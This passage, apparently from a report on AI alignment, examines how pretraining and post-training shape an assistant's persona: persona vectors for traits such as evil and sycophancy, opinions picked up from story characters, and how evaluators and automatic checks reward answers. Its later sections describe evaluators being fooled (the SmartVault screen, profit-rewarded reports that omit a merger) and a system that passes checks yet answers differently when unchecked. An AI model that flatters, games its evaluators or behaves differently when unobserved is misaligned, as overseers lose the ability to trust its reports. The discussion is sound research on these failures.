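Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, investigated when such characters first appear. They used 17 saved versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from different stages of pretraining. For each trait, they had the model continue one set of prompts about a character with the trait and another about a character with the opposite trait. They then subtracted the average activations for the second set from those for the first. The difference is a direction in the network's activations, called a persona vector. Adding this vector while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

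They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining and may have existed earlier, but the method requires a model that can write coherently. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the finished assistant. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The researchers infer that post-training adjusts traits the model already has instead of building them from nothing. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus, though most traits were easier to bring out in its finished version.

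Olmo 3's post-training has three stages, so the researchers could see which one weakened each vector. Training on demonstrations weakened only rudeness. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers weakened evil and sycophancy. The last stage, which rewards answers that pass automatic checks for correctness, had little further effect. In this model, preference training changed the Assistant's character more than the last stage did.

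The four traits do not include expertise. Sycophancy is the closest to the human simulator problem, because a sycophantic character agrees with people whether or not they are right. A similar study could extract vectors for well-informed and misinformed writers, then test whether each stage of post-training changes the accuracy of answers or only their tone.

### Whose views the Assistant picks up

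The Assistant can also absorb opinions from people it resembles. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on invented stories about human characters. In one set, some characters argue for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today. The stories hint at each character's university through details such as an old Yale sweatshirt.

The researchers then asked the model open questions about moral priorities. It favored future generations in 54.8% of its answers if characters from elite universities had defended that position, and in 21.1% if they had defended the opposite one. When the researchers assigned universities at random, the figure was 27.5%. In other experiments, the Assistant took on more habits from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones. The researchers conclude that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people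 from elite universities, although nobody had trained it to do so.

Moral priorities can't be checked like facts, so the experiment doesn't show that elite characters would also change the model's factual beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that credibility had little effect on those beliefs. But if resemblance affects factual beliefs as it does opinions, the Assistant could adopt the errors of polite, educated advisers more readily than the knowledge of rude experts.

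The results in *Story Imprinting* are also hard to explain with the persona selection model. The stories are about other people, so they give no direct evidence about the Assistant's character. Some of the habits the Assistant adopted, such as mentioning bees when told not to do something, don't belong to any recognisable kind of person. The researchers think the language model may instead carry a learned pattern over to situations it represents similarly.

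In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to control where the Assistant's values come from. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another language model wrote the comments, following a written set of values. The researchers put a special marker before each comment and later used the same marker for the Assistant's replies. The network still learned about the world from the documents, while also learning from the comments how the Assistant would respond to what it read.

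Three-billion-parameter models followed the written values more closely when trained on the comments from the start of pretraining than when trained on them only near the end. The benefit shrank if the post-training answers did not match the character in the comments. In moral dilemmas, the models trained on comments from the start also ranked truthfulness among their highest values. A character that values truthfulness will try to report what it believes, but its beliefs still come from the documents.

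### Authors supply answers and evaluators choose among them

Kang and colleagues also built a system in which a base model writes several possible replies and a post-trained model selects one without changing it. The selected replies were almost as close to human text as the base model's replies without selection. An ordinary assistant combines these two roles in a single network, so separating them makes it easier to see what each contributes.

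Suppose a base model writes eight answers to the knuckle question, each with the 41% chance of being true from the earlier example. At least one will be true 98.5% of the time, so a selector who knows the facts will nearly always pick a true answer. A selector who believes the arthritis story will pick a true answer only if all eight are true, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. If the selector can't tell and picks at random, the probability stays at 41%.

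Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on a single model. In a common version, developers penalize the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The best policy then gives each answer x a probability proportional to

p(x | c) × exp(r(x, c) / β)

where r(x, c) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first factor comes from the authors of the training text and the second from the evaluator. The formula describes an ideal result that real training only approximates.

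If the evaluator cannot tell a true answer from a false one and rewards them equally, the second factor cancels out. What the authors wrote then determines how likely each answer is, and persona conditioning can still help. If the false answer looks better to the evaluator, it gets a higher reward, which counteracts the authors' knowledge. This happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments with evaluators who were short of time.

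The paper also notes that if the base model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward. It is unclear whether post-training can get past this limit in practice. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn forms of encryption that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to acquire new chess skills through fine-tuning.

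A current assistant may have several kinds of evaluator: human raters who compare answers, other language models that grade them, and programs that check those with a definite result. A model grader was trained on far more text than any rater has read, and may identify the knuckle story as a misconception. But it learned from human text and often from human judgements, so using one can replace a rater's mistakes with mistakes that many raters and writers share.

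### When a check can replace the evaluator's view

An automatic check makes training depend less on human judgement when its result depends on the fact itself and people could not have judged the answer unaided. For example, a program can check a proposed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with the original number, even if nobody knew the factors beforehand. The reward then depends on arithmetic, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it would impress a rater. A program that verifies each step of a formal proof works the same way, provided that the formal statement matches what people meant.

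Many checks depend more heavily on people. A program that compares answers with an answer key can be no more accurate than the person who wrote the key. The key still helps if an expert had plenty of time to write it, because training then doesn't rely on a rushed rater judging how convincing an answer sounds. But if the key contains the knuckle story, the model will learn it. Tests for computer programs have a similar weakness, because they cover only the cases their author thought of.

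The check becomes the evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' terms, and a capable system will learn any of the check's mistakes that it can predict. The SmartVault could also use an automatic check, with a program instead of a human rater looking for a diamond in the camera's image. A screen in front of the camera would fool the program as well as it would fool a human rater.

An accurate check on a result may also leave the system's explanation unchecked. In the stock trade example, a program can measure the profit exactly and reward the system for it. But the owner wanted to know about the merger, and the profit is the same whether or not the system mentions it. More training of this kind could improve the system's merger forecasts without making its reports more honest.

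Developers may hope that an assistant trained to answer checkable questions correctly will also be truthful on questions that can't be checked. The persona selection model gives some reason for this hope, since a careful and honest expert would pass the checks. But someone who cares only about passing would pass them too, and would answer differently from the expert when nobody could check.
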